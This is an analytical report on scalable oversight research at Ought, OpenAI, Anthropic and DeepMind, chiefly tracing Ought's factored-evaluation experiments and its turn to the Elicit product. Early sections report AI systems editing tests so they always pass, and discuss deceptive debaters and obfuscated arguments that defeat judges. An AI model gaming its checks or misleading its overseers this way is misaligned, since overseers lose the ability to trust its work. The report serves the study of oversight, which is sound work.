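# What decided the fate of scalable oversight programs at Ought, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

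## What scalable oversight programs are, and how to tell what decided their fate

Scalable oversight is research on how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI whose work they could not judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. Ought (a small nonprofit), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each run a scalable oversight program, meaning a sustained effort with its own staff, budget and research questions. Google DeepMind's researchers call the subject "amplified oversight". This report is about why the four programs fared very differently.

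Suppose a city official has to approve a ninety-page report, written by an AI system, on whether to replace a bridge. The report makes about 400 factual claims, and checking each one takes ten minutes, so checking them all would take about 67 hours. The official has one afternoon, which is enough to check twenty claims chosen at random. If a single false claim tips the recommendation, that sample has only a one-in-twenty chance of including it. More time would not fully solve the problem, because some of the claims concern metal fatigue and the official is not an engineer.

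Approvals like this one also affect training, because in reinforcement learning from human feedback developers reinforce the behaviour that human evaluators rate highly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) notes that this works very well when evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad, and gives a million lines of complicated code as an example where they could not. An official who approves persuasive reports with buried mistakes would in effect be training the system to write more of them. Automatic checks have a similar weakness. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), AI systems in slightly misconfigured software-engineering environments often edit the tests so that they always pass, and in some cases the dishonesty has spread to settings unrelated to coding.

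### The approaches, and what would count for or against them

Factored cognition means splitting a hard thinking task into small pieces, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment: a person has fifteen minutes to answer a question but can hand out tasks to 100 fast copies of themselves, each of whom can call on 100 more, which makes 10,000 helpers at the second level. For the bridge report, one helper might check the arithmetic in a single table while another looks up whether a cited inspection gives the stated figure. Using this method to check an existing answer, rather than produce a new one, is called factored evaluation. Small, explicit steps make good training data, so an AI model could learn to do the helpers' work.

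The idea of splitting a problem among people gains support if participants who each see only a small part can together solve what none of them could solve alone in the short time each has, and loses it if the parts stop making sense once separated. Failures are harder to interpret. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) notes that some participants could not have solved the problems even undivided, so splitting may not be why an attempt failed. A fair test therefore needs a comparison with similar people working on the whole problem.

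Debate sets two AI systems against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version in which both systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A judge who knows less than the debaters, either a person or a weaker model, then picks the winner. Because only one side can win, training rewards each system for exposing the other's errors. If an answer is too long for the judge to read, the debaters can reveal small parts of it.

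A short debate can settle a long dispute because it follows only one line of argument. Suppose the bridge report gives a total cost based on 1,024 invoices, and the total is wrong. The challenger asks for the subtotal of each half. If the two subtotals add up to the false total, at least one of them is false, and the challenger picks a false one. After ten halvings, one invoice is left, and the official can read it. Irving and colleagues work through the same procedure for counting prime numbers. Debate depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical question.

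That claim could fail because the challenger in the invoice example has to know which half is wrong, and this isn't always possible. An obfuscated argument is a false argument split into so many hard steps that an honest opponent cannot find the flawed one. If dishonest debaters can produce such arguments at will, debate is unreliable no matter how careful the judge is.

Short of that, the evidence is about judges' accuracy, and the choice of baseline matters a good deal. The usual one is "consultancy", where a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position, as the official is with the report. Debate should make judges more accurate than consultancy does. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah,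 Farquhar and Dragan (2024) add the more demanding condition that stronger debaters must make judges much more accurate if debate is to succeed in the long run.

Two features of the set-up can change the answer. The first is information asymmetry, which many experiments create by letting the debaters read a text that the judge cannot. This is convenient, but lacking a text is not quite the same as being unable to follow an argument. The second is the choice of judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its result in its title, which means that a disappointing experiment with AI judges may be weak evidence about human judges. Other work studies the model being trained rather than the judge's accuracy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), on training with AI feedback, examines whether a model rewarded through debate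 becomes more accurate or learns to game its reward.

Sandwiching is a way to test oversight methods, including debate. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed placing a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group has to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model, and doctors would then grade it. An oversight method succeeds if the non-experts come close to the experts' standard and have good reason to trust their answers. Confident wrong answers count heavily against a method, because outside the experiment there would be no expert to catch them.

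Weak-to-strong supervision replaces the human supervisor with a small model. Burns and colleagues train a weak model on correct answers, use its imperfect labels to train a much stronger one, and see how far the student surpasses its teacher, an effect they call weak-to-strong generalization. For comparison they also train the strong model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

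$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached the ceiling despite weak supervision. High values across many kinds of task would be good news, but values near zero on the tasks that matter most for safety would be bad news.

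Burns and colleagues acknowledge two reasons why even a high value may not carry over to future models. Future models may be very good at imitating human mistakes, while today's strong models may have learned little about how weak models err. Today's models have also been trained on a great deal of human work on the tested tasks, which may make their knowledge unusually easy to draw out.

A single success would not show that any of these approaches will keep working, because the systems they supervise keep improving. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues (2025) on four oversight games, including debate, in which oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

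### Ending a team, a research line or a method

The closing of a team and the end of its research are separate events, though news reports often treat them as one. A team is a group of people with a manager and a budget. A research line is a question that people pursue over years, such as whether debate helps a judge find the truth. A method is one way of studying that question, for example with human debaters instead of AI ones.

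A research program can end in different ways, and an explanation that fits one may not fit another. A company can dissolve a team but continue its research line in another department, or keep the team and drop one of its lines. Shah and colleagues, for example, write that their group decided not to invest more in the "science of deep learning", the study of why training works as it does, because it had more promising things to do. Researchers can also abandon a method because they think they have found a better way to pursue the same research line. A bad experimental result is a natural reason to change a method, but a much weaker reason to dissolve a team, whose members could try something else.

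### Four candidate causes

Experimental evidence covers what the decision-makers knew about whether the approach worked, including unpublished results. Personnel covers departures, failed hiring and conflicts. A program that depends on two or three researchers can stop when they leave, regardless of its results.

Commercial priorities cover the pull of products and revenue, along with compute and funding. Cotra observed in 2021 that work on aligning the most capable models had only just become possible, and mostly only inside industry labs. Such a lab could use the chips that run an oversight experiment to train or serve a product instead. When a team runs out of compute, it is therefore usually because someone chose to use it elsewhere, and counting compute as a separate cause would hide that choice. The label fits a nonprofit less well, since its donors are not customers. For a nonprofit,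 the test is whether money was easier to find for a product than for research.

Timelines are beliefs about how many years remain until AI matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Someone who expects powerful AI within three years may give up on slow experiments with human participants, or may decide that oversight is urgent and double its budget. Timelines are the hardest cause to identify because they tend to affect programs through decisions about staff and money. It helps to check whether an organisation that cites short timelines also dropped its other slow projects.

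### Tests for a decisive cause

A decisive cause is one without which the decision would probably have gone the other way. Political scientists face a similar problem when they explain a single event, and *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts evidence by what it can prove. Failing a "hoop" test eliminates an explanation, but passing does not confirm it. A "smoking gun" confirms an explanation, though its absence does not rule the explanation out. Most evidence is weaker than either, a "straw in the wind" that makes an explanation only slightly more or less likely. A "doubly decisive" test, which confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals, is rare.

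Timing is a hoop test, meaning that it can rule out a proposed cause but cannot confirm one. A result or resignation cannot have influenced a decision if the decision-makers learned of it after they had decided. They may have learned of a result months before its publication, so the relevant date is when they learned of it.

Reasons given at the time deserve more weight than reasons given later. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategy, and two years later asked them what it had been. In 58 percent of cases, the two accounts disagreed. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined the study and found the problem less serious, provided that the measure used to collect the reports is reliable. A podcast interview five years after the event hardly meets that condition,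 and a private memo from the week of the decision is much closer to conclusive evidence.

If another group saw the same result and continued its program, the result alone did not force anyone to stop. It may still have decided the matter for a group that did stop, since the other group may have had more money or patience.

A final clue is where the work went. Researchers who leave and continue the same research elsewhere evidently weren't convinced that it had failed. If they drop it in their new jobs too, bad results or changed timelines are more likely explanations. If the old employer continues the work without them, their departure did not decide the program's fate.

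An invented example shows how these tests combine. A company has a six-person team working on debate. On 4 March, the team's largest experiment shows that judges who watched debates did no better than judges who saw only the question. On 20 March, the team's lead resigns. In April, the company closes the team and moves the remaining five people to its chatbot. An outsider could blame the result, the resignation or the chatbot, but couldn't tell from these facts alone which was responsible.

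A few more facts would help identify the cause. If the company had already decided in a January budget memo to move the whole team to the chatbot from April, both events in March came too late to affect the decision. If there was no such memo, and the company advertised for a new lead on 25 March, then it meant to continue even after seeing the result, and a failure to find anyone would suggest that the program ended for lack of a lead. If the lead is now running the same experiment elsewhere with better-trained judges, the lead saw the result as a reason to change the method and probably didn't resign over it. And if a university group got the same result that spring and went straight on to a follow-up, the result could at least be read more hopefully.

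The result and the resignation may both have been decisive. Perhaps the company would have replaced the lead after a good result, and would have tolerated a bad result under the old lead. In a 2019 addendum, Collier endorses later work showing that rival explanations need not exclude one another. But if either event would have been enough to close the team, then neither was decisive on its own.

### Limits of the record

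Leaders tend to explain their own changes of course favourably. Golden suggests that the mismatches came from faulty memory or from attempts to put past behaviour in a good light. But when Giolito and Golsorkhi interviewed 21 chief executives and board chairs of large European financial firms for *We made a mistake* (2025), they found that acknowledging strategic errors was a broad theme. Such an admission is better evidence than a claim that everything went to plan, because it goes against the speaker's interest.

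Departing staff are also imperfect witnesses, because they may be angry and are not a random sample of employees. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* compares a hospital's exit interviews, which cover only nurses who left, with a study that also followed those who stayed. If most of those who stayed had the same complaint, the complaint alone does not explain why anyone left. Some former staff are also legally bound. In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Hill counted 13 signatories, six of them anonymous, and quoted their complaint that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". A month earlier, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) had reported on exit contracts that linked equity to agreements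 not to criticise the company. A former employee's silence is therefore weak evidence of contentment, particularly before OpenAI released former staff from those agreements.

Companies rarely publish internal budgets, so commercial priorities are easy to suspect and hard to demonstrate. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, from a British research centre on higher education, borrows the example of checking one's pocket for change. Finding none is strong evidence that there is none, because a search would have found it. The lack of a published budget cut is much weaker evidence that no cut happened, since a company would probably not have published one. If a team used to release papers every few months and then stops, the lack of papers is stronger evidence that the work has stopped. The briefing also warns against saving a favourite explanation by adjusting it each time a fact doesn't fit. Someone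 who blames commercial pressure for the end of a program, and then learns that its budget was rising, can reply that the money came with conditions, but needs evidence of those conditions.

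## Ought's factored cognition experiments, 2017 to 2019

Andreas Stuhlmüller, who had worked in Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought to find out how machine learning could help people think through hard questions. Its main project tested factored cognition on human participants. In 2018, before Ought had run any multi-person experiments, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave it $525,000 and noted that the group expected to become more empirical and "application-driven" over time, depending on how the research went.

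Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, needed to know whether hard thinking can be divided into small pieces because another of his methods, iterated amplification, depends on it. In that method, a person answers questions with the help of assistants, and developers train a model to imitate the person and assistants working together. Copies of that model become the person's assistants in the next round. Repeating this should produce increasingly capable models through steps that a person would endorse. If hard thinking can't be divided into small pieces, extra assistants add little and the models stop improving.

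In 2019 Christiano also argued that human experts are a useful stand-in for powerful AI. He reasoned that a system trained to maximise a measurable score behaves, at best, like an expert paid to maximise it, so a scheme that gets good work out of self-interested experts might do the same for AI. He wanted such experiments to be working at scale before models were strong enough to take part, and he expected to learn enough from them to revise the scheme substantially or reject it. Christiano was also a donor to Ought and sat on its board. Open Philanthropy's case for its grant rested partly on trust in his judgement, so its endorsement and his are weaker evidence than two independent endorsements would be.

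### Producing answers piece by piece

Ought worked mostly on software at first. In mid-2018 it reported only informal tests with single users, and admitted that it should have run basic multi-user experiments by then. A side project on predicting people's considered judgments from their quick ones had taken about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time for "relatively little scientific gain".

The multi-user sessions began late that year, in a web app called Mosaic. Each participant saw one question in a "workspace" and could either answer it or pass subquestions to other participants, who saw no other part of the problem. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, drawn from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Most questions came from the reading comprehension part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and participants usually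 had 90 seconds per workspace.

A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours. Since the sessions lasted an hour, the groups finished only a few questions. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of them with more time, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The 90-second limit also made people frantic, so Ought decided to restrict how much text each participant could read and write instead.

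Ought also ran a looser experiment called Relay, in which participants worked on a programming puzzle one after another. Each had ten minutes and then handed code and notes to the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up, and participants made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four. But the attempts totaled only 47 hours, or about 70 minutes per puzzle, and each newcomer spent part of their ten minutes catching up. Many players were also strangers who took part once or twice, and some introduced bugs that later players had to find. Ought regarded both sets of experiments as practice in running experiments, not as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

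### Checking answers instead of producing them

In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, and asked participants to choose between two existing answers. Ought gave four reasons for the switch:

- If experts, or models trained in the ordinary way, can already produce good answers, there is no point in rebuilding those answers from small pieces. It is enough to be able to tell which ones are good.
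- Checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku.
- Producing an answer to any interesting question took an enormous tree of subquestions. Ought could have let fully informed helpers answer most of them and let an adversary pick which ones to expand, but that would already have been close to factored evaluation.
- A human demonstration shows a model what to do, but does not say how bad a near miss is. A judgment that one answer beats another can serve directly as a training reward.

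Only one of the four reasons, the size of the trees, came from Ought's experiments. The other three would have held in 2017, before anyone had answered a question in Mosaic. Ought was changing its method while continuing the same line of research.

The new experiments used a game about music reviews. A judge had to decide what a Pitchfork reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, which was never the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. The honest expert gave a true answer, and the malicious expert gave a false but plausible one. Neither could misquote the review or lie about where a quotation appeared in it, and those quotations were the only hard facts in the game.

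The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Suppose the honest expert says the reviewer was disappointed and the malicious expert says the reviewer was delighted. The judge might ask whether the reviewer prefers the band's previous album. One expert answers yes and the other no, and a new judge decides between them. The new judge starts a new game with the same 650-character limit and can also ask up to six questions. The first judge receives whichever answer the new judge picks. A branch ends only when a judge feels able to choose without asking another question.

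If every judge used all six questions, two levels would produce 42 subquestions and three levels would produce 258. One real tree reached 42 subquestions, on which 22 participants worked through 195 assignments. After more than two months, the original question still had no answer. Ought called this an extreme example, but the game's rules allow that many subquestions in only two levels. An unfinished tree also gives no evidence of whether its judge would have picked the honest expert.

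Ought's remedy was a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the experts agreed on a single path through the tree and accepted each other's answers everywhere else. Like debate, this saves work by following one line of argument, and it is presumably just as vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

Ought had also hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but they mostly found tricks that suited these particular rules and music reviews. Some proposals were more general. For example, William Saunders, who led Ought's machine learning work, and Christiano suggested that the judge always begin by asking the experts what procedure to use for comparing the answers. Ought considered none of the proposals sufficient, and concluded that a few people with a background in probability and logic would have to work on strategy full-time. Skilled players also made careless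 mistakes, and one mistake can let the malicious expert win, so Ought planned to give each task to several people and combine their answers.

In October 2019 Ought said it had not yet shown that factored evaluation "works reliably" on these reviews. By then, more than 60 participants were working a combined 150-plus hours a week. At the advertised rate of $25 an hour, their pay came to around $3,750 a week, or about a fifth of the $1 million a year that Christiano said Ought was spending. Ought's next step was to have staff write the strategies and test them on single-layer trees.

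Meanwhile, Ought had tried to automate the splitting of questions with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. One system handled questions that combine several facts, such as where the river that begins at Shannon Pot ends. It split each question into parts, searched Google for each part and combined the results, and it answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Another test used estimation problems, such as how many cells are in a certain tiny frog, which a person might split into the volumes of the frog and of one cell. GPT-2's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time, and it learned to split the questions at all only after Ought had put the data into a rigid format.

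Ought called these results "initial (weak) evidence" that training language models to decompose questions might be promising. It is hard to conclude more from them, because Ought gave no figure for GPT-2 answering the same questions without decomposing them, and a step can differ from the human one and still be sensible. It was clearer that language models could not yet replace the participants, so every further experiment would need many hours of human work.

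### The January 2020 study

The most careful experiment of the period appeared in January 2020 in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by Saunders, Stuhlmüller and four colleagues. Ought replaced the open-ended game with short, fixed arguments. The "experts" were people who had read a whole film review from Roger Ebert's site. One expert wrote a claim about the review that they considered either at least 90% or at most 10% likely to be true. That expert then built the best case for the claim, whether or not it was true, and another expert added quotations from the review to rebut it.

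The result was a claim tree, which came in three versions. At depth 0 it was the claim alone. At depth 1 the claim had supporting quotations and rebuttals. At depth 2 the claim was supported by subclaims, each with its own quotations. A judge saw only one step of the tree and estimated, from 0% to 100%, how likely its claim was to be true given the evidence for it. Nobody saw the whole argument, whereas in debate the judge usually does.

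At least four people judged each step, and the method turned their estimates into a verdict using two settings, a percentile and a threshold. A step passed if the estimate at the chosen percentile exceeded the threshold. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%, because a quarter of the way along the three gaps between the estimates is three-quarters of the way from 10% to 20%. Under a "weakest-link" rule, the method classified the whole claim as false if any step failed.

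One of Ought's sample claims is that a film "takes a progressive stance on gender relations". Suppose its tree has two subclaims, that the reviewer admires the heroine's independence and that the reviewer mocks the male lead's views. That gives three steps to judge. Here are some invented estimates, with the 25th percentile of each set:

- The main claim, assuming both subclaims are true: 60, 70, 80 and 90, which gives 67.5.
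- The subclaim about the heroine, given its quotations: 55, 65, 75 and 85, which gives 62.5.
- The subclaim about the male lead, given its quotations: 30, 50, 80 and 90, which gives 45.

With a threshold of 50%, the subclaim about the male lead fails, so the whole claim fails too, although the average estimate for that step was 62.5%.

Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, using 2,722 judgments. For each depth, the researchers searched for the percentile and threshold at which the method accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims the method accepted. Accuracy is the share of all claims it classified correctly.

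| Depth | Judgments | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 826 | 72 | 59% | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 344 | 30 | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1,552 | 1 | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2 the method accepted eleven claims, ten of them true, and wrongly rejected fourteen other true ones. (The published counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, so those rows seem to include two trees that the analysis was meant to leave out.)

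The rise in accuracy from 0.55 to 0.69 may not show progress, because the settings were chosen after seeing the data. The judges at depth 0 had no evidence, and when asked to guess whether each claim was true, they were right on 20 out of 51. Yet the chosen settings gave them above-chance accuracy and perfect precision, the latter based on only two accepted claims. The same search was bound to inflate the results at depths 1 and 2 as well.

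The sample was also small. At depth 2, factored evaluation was right on 34 of 49 trees, and rejecting every claim would have been right on 25. The ordinary margin of error on that accuracy of 0.69 is about 0.13 either way, before any allowance for the fitted settings. Ought wrote that its results did not show whether depths 1 and 2 differed significantly. Some depth-2 judges had also been allowed to read a little more text. The comparison between depths matters because the case for factored cognition depends on more levels helping.

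Ought also published what happens at depth 2 under three different settings:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

A threshold of 50% at the 25th percentile is a natural choice, but it lowers accuracy to 0.59. With a threshold of 75% at the median, the method judges only two more claims correctly than it would by rejecting them all. For example, the invented tree about gender relations passes the 29% threshold at the 1st percentile, where its weakest step scores 30.6%, but fails under both of the other settings.

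The best settings are odd because they in effect let the most sceptical judge of any step reject the claim. With seven or eight estimates per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate. A depth-2 tree collected about 32 estimates, and its claim survived only if practically none of them fell below 23%. Ought had wanted several judges per step to smooth out individual mistakes, but this rule gives those mistakes more influence. It also makes a step more likely to fail as more people judge it, and Ought had not fixed the number of judges.

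The judges' scores probably contained some real signal. At the 25th percentile, nine of the trees with false claims had a step that scored below 25%, compared with one of the trees with true claims. Chance would seldom produce a gap that wide. But the Ought employees who built the trees knew which claims were false, and they may have been worse at arguing for those. If so, the judges were detecting half-hearted arguments, which a capable AI system trying to win would not make.

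Ought's study of the errors is more informative than its headline numbers. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, it counted nine false claims that passed (the published precision implies eight). One was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Ought wrote the problem in terms of probabilities, with $S$ for the claim, $q$ for the short quotation and $t$ for the full text:

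$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad \text{but} \quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

The quotation makes the claim seem likely, but the full review makes it very unlikely. The rebutting expert could answer only with quotations of around 200 characters, and no passage of that length corrected the false impression. In eight of the nine cases, judges also failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing, which is hard to spot in a single step and impossible to point out by quoting.

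Twelve true claims failed. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of those failures, and better quality control might have prevented them. Other failures look more fundamental. For example, a reviewer can praise a film over a whole paragraph without saying much in any one sentence, so short quotations do not convey the praise. Ought hoped that larger trees would capture such cases, but had not tried them.

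### The follow-ups that did not appear

For its next experiment, Ought proposed choosing claims before anyone built trees for them, checking that experts argued equally well for true and false claims, and giving judges the same amount of text at every depth. It also proposed fixing its settings in advance and recruiting more participants, so that fewer people would see several steps of one tree. Rebuttals could be claims with their own evidence instead of bare quotations. Because judges had disagreed widely, Ought also considered starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. Beyond that, it wanted to try trees of depth 5 and claims about entire collections of books.

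In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Evans (2020) presented the study as a way to learn whether amplification and debate were viable. Around 2023 Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing participant in alignment debates, asked in a comment whether this had been the final update. Dai did not find the experiments "very conclusive" and asked what had happened to the promised follow-ups. Nobody had replied by September 2025.

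Ought's list of outputs from its factored cognition project includes no experiment with human participants after January 2020. The later entries, from September 2022, are a programming library and a tutorial for building systems out of many small calls to a language model. In *AMA Ought*, a public question session in August 2022, someone asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition outside Elicit, Ought's research assistant. Ought's staff first answered "not sure" and then named interested researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind.

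### Does decomposition fail in general?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the answer was already visible in how companies work. Companies try to split up intellectual work every day and are bad at it, he wrote, because good coordination and clean divisions between tasks are scarce. He expected one person who knew both contract law and what a contract was for to write a much better contract than a business owner and a lawyer working together. People had had centuries and strong financial incentives to fix this, he argued. He thought occasional successes such as production lines were not enough, because a general method of alignment would have to split nearly every problem it was applied to. Wentworth labelled the piece a deliberately one-sided rant that he did not fully endorse.

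Wentworth took Relay as confirmation. A participant had told him that people spent their few minutes trying to understand the notes and repeated each other's work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. This account is believable, but Relay provides the weakest evidence of Ought's experiments, because its rules did not require anyone to split a problem into self-contained parts and it did not involve checking answers. Wentworth also recalled predicting in the summer of 2019 that Ought's upcoming experiment would fail. Relay had been running since the previous autumn, so he may have been thinking of another experiment, or misremembered.

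Optimists and pessimists about factored cognition could both expect the poor Relay result. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, had predicted before the first game that one of the puzzles would take a relay team more than fifty times as long as it would take him. He remained hopeful about factored cognition, partly because he thought Ought had sought out the hardest cases.

Wei Dai questioned the comparison with companies. He argued that economists attribute much of the inefficiency of firms to people's differing interests, whereas copies of one model in a tree would share a single goal and provide almost unlimited free labour. Wentworth replied that coordination is mostly a problem of information. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people with broadly shared goals, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. In a very large tree, he said, a persuasive message can spread upwards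 whether or not it is true, even if everyone means well. Dai was sceptical of such trees for other reasons, and was asking for a better argument more than defending them. His objection also applies to Ought's experiments, because if employees are a poor guide to copies of a model, paid strangers judging film reviews are not obviously a better one.

Shah argued, and Wentworth accepted, that teaching an elaborate procedure to every member of a human organisation takes more effort as the organisation grows, while teaching it to one model is enough for all of its copies. Wentworth replied that if so much depends on such procedures, testing them on people should be a high priority, and said he knew of nobody except Ought who had done anything of the kind.

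Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer at the time of the experiments, did not want to trade examples, which she called an "endless and uninteresting game". She asked instead how alignment researchers could get better at learning from results, for instance through preregistration and some kind of institutional memory. Her questions were good and applied to Ought as much as to anyone, but they did not answer Wentworth. He replied that existing organisations supply far more evidence than any new experiment could, and far more cheaply. He is right about the cost, but companies cannot supply the comparison that matters for oversight, between a judge who sees one step of an argument and a judge who sees all of it, when someone competent is trying to deceive them both.

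### What the results could justify

Ought repeatedly changed its methods, and its experiments gave it good reasons to do so. It moved from producing answers to checking them, and then from open-ended games to fixed arguments. The results also justified caution about scale, because there was little point in paying for trees of depth 5 while judges disagreed this much about trees of depth 2.

The experiments did not show that factored cognition fails. Ought never compared its judges with similar people who could see the whole argument, and never tested whether accuracy keeps rising with depth. The results also gave no grounds for recommending the method for supervising AI, because no experiment had shown judges reliably choosing the honest answer against a determined opponent. A funder who read the 2020 study could reasonably have paid for another year of work or declined to.

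Explaining Ought's later turn to a product by these results therefore requires evidence that its leaders saw them as a failure. In January 2020 they wrote that they were "excited" by the foundations they had laid and wanted bigger trees, which suggests they did not.

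## Ought's change to a product company, 2020 to 2026

Ought's last published experiments with human participants date from late 2019. In 2020 it turned to a forecasting tool called Elicit, which it later rebuilt as a research assistant using OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In September 2023 it sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, and most of Ought's staff moved there.

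### From forecasts to literature reviews

In February, a month after publishing the film-review study, Ought (2020) announced that it had raised $3.8 million. It was still working "mostly with human experts", but it also described itself as an "unusual research-product hybrid organization".

The first version of Elicit was for judgmental forecasts, which rely on human judgment because there is too little data for a statistical model. To forecast SpaceX's value in 2030, for example, a user would assign probabilities to ranges of possible values. The ranges could overlap, and the probabilities didn't have to add up to 100%. Elicit then drew the resulting curve and showed other beliefs those probabilities implied.

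Users did most of the thinking themselves, but Ought planned for language models to take over gradually, by suggesting subquestions and eventually whole decompositions for the user to accept or reject. In November 2020 Ought called forecasting a "proving ground" for delegating thinking to machines. Long-term forecasts give no quick feedback to train on, and a model that only imitates people probably won't far surpass them. Ought expected that doing better would require something like factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate, all of which it described as unproven.

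Ought soon found that its users had more trouble doing the research behind their beliefs than putting numbers on them. It later gave the same reason for abandoning Ergo, its code library for combining human forecasts with statistical ones. Jungwon Byun described what came next in a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*. Ought put up a web page that barely described the product and asked the people who signed up why they had come. Most wanted help with literature reviews. The team had already rejected that idea because it expected many competitors, and it still didn't want to pursue it.

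Stuhlmüller nevertheless built a prototype in a weekend. Its answers and the papers behind them were often irrelevant, so the team printed out bad results and hung them on the wall as a reproach. Byun aimed to release a new feature every week and double the number of users every month. She dates the decision to build a product to the start of 2021. Ought had already described a working Elicit in November 2020, so she probably means the decision to build the research assistant.

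Literature reviews suited Ought's interest in splitting up tasks. In the most thorough kind, the systematic review, about five people spend more than a year narrowing perhaps 10,000 papers to between fifty and a few hundred. Two people usually extract the key details from each paper, and a third checks them. Researchers had already documented how to divide this task, while Ought's music-review players had never found a good general strategy for dividing theirs.

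OpenAI listed Elicit among its first partner apps in December 2021, according to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. By August 2022 about 10,000 people used it each month, up from 1,500 in the spring.

### The 2023 spin-off

The new company, Elicit, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a stated public purpose. It had raised $9 million by the time Ought announced the sale. Ought received a stake in Elicit in return for the intellectual property.

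A nonprofit that sells its main asset to its own managers could easily accept too low a price. Ought therefore left the decision to an independent board whose members had no conflicts of interest in the new company. They were Christiano, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and Owain Evans, who had presented the film-review study on LessWrong. They took advice from nonprofit lawyers and obtained an outside valuation. They argued that the sale would let Elicit raise money and grow, and that the stake made the deal prudent for Ought even on financial grounds alone. Their announcement gave neither the price nor the size of the stake, so outsiders cannot check the financial claim.

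Christiano approved the sale, though he had wanted the human experiments more than almost anyone. The board was deciding who should own Elicit. The experiments had ended more than three years earlier, and a vote against the sale would not have restarted them.

The board expected Ought's operations to be "minimal for the next few years" and said Ought might resume its activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors. Ought's *Updates* has no entry after the spin-off.

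### Supervising the process

Ought maintained that the way Elicit worked made it a continuation of Ought's research. In April 2022 Ought distinguished between two ways of building AI systems. Developers train an outcome-based system on the quality of its final results and leave the steps to the model. For a process-based system, they break the task into steps that people can understand, and they supervise each step.

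Ought's staff gave an example in Ought's *AMA*, the August 2022 question session. A researcher wants to know whether a medical study was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. Elicit could split the question roughly like this:

- Were the participants kept in the dark?
  - Did the study use a placebo?
    - Which paragraphs discuss placebos?
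    - Does this particular paragraph say that there was one?
  - Could participants tell which group they were in?
- Were the researchers kept in the dark too?

At the lowest level, a model takes one paragraph and returns a confidence level and the most relevant phrases. If the final answer is wrong, a user can trace the mistake to the paragraph that caused it. This is factored cognition with language models in place of Ought's paid participants.

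Ought argued for process supervision on both practical and safety grounds. Nobody can train a model on the outcomes of a decision if they will take thirty years to appear, but people can judge whether the reasoning behind it is sound. Ought also worried that a powerful model that learns only from ratings of its final output may find ways to earn good ratings without doing what its developers intended. It hoped to reduce this risk by using smaller models for the individual steps and not training all the steps together towards one final score. It also thought the industry would find it hard to leave whichever approach it settled on, especially an outcome-based one, so it made sense to push for process supervision early.

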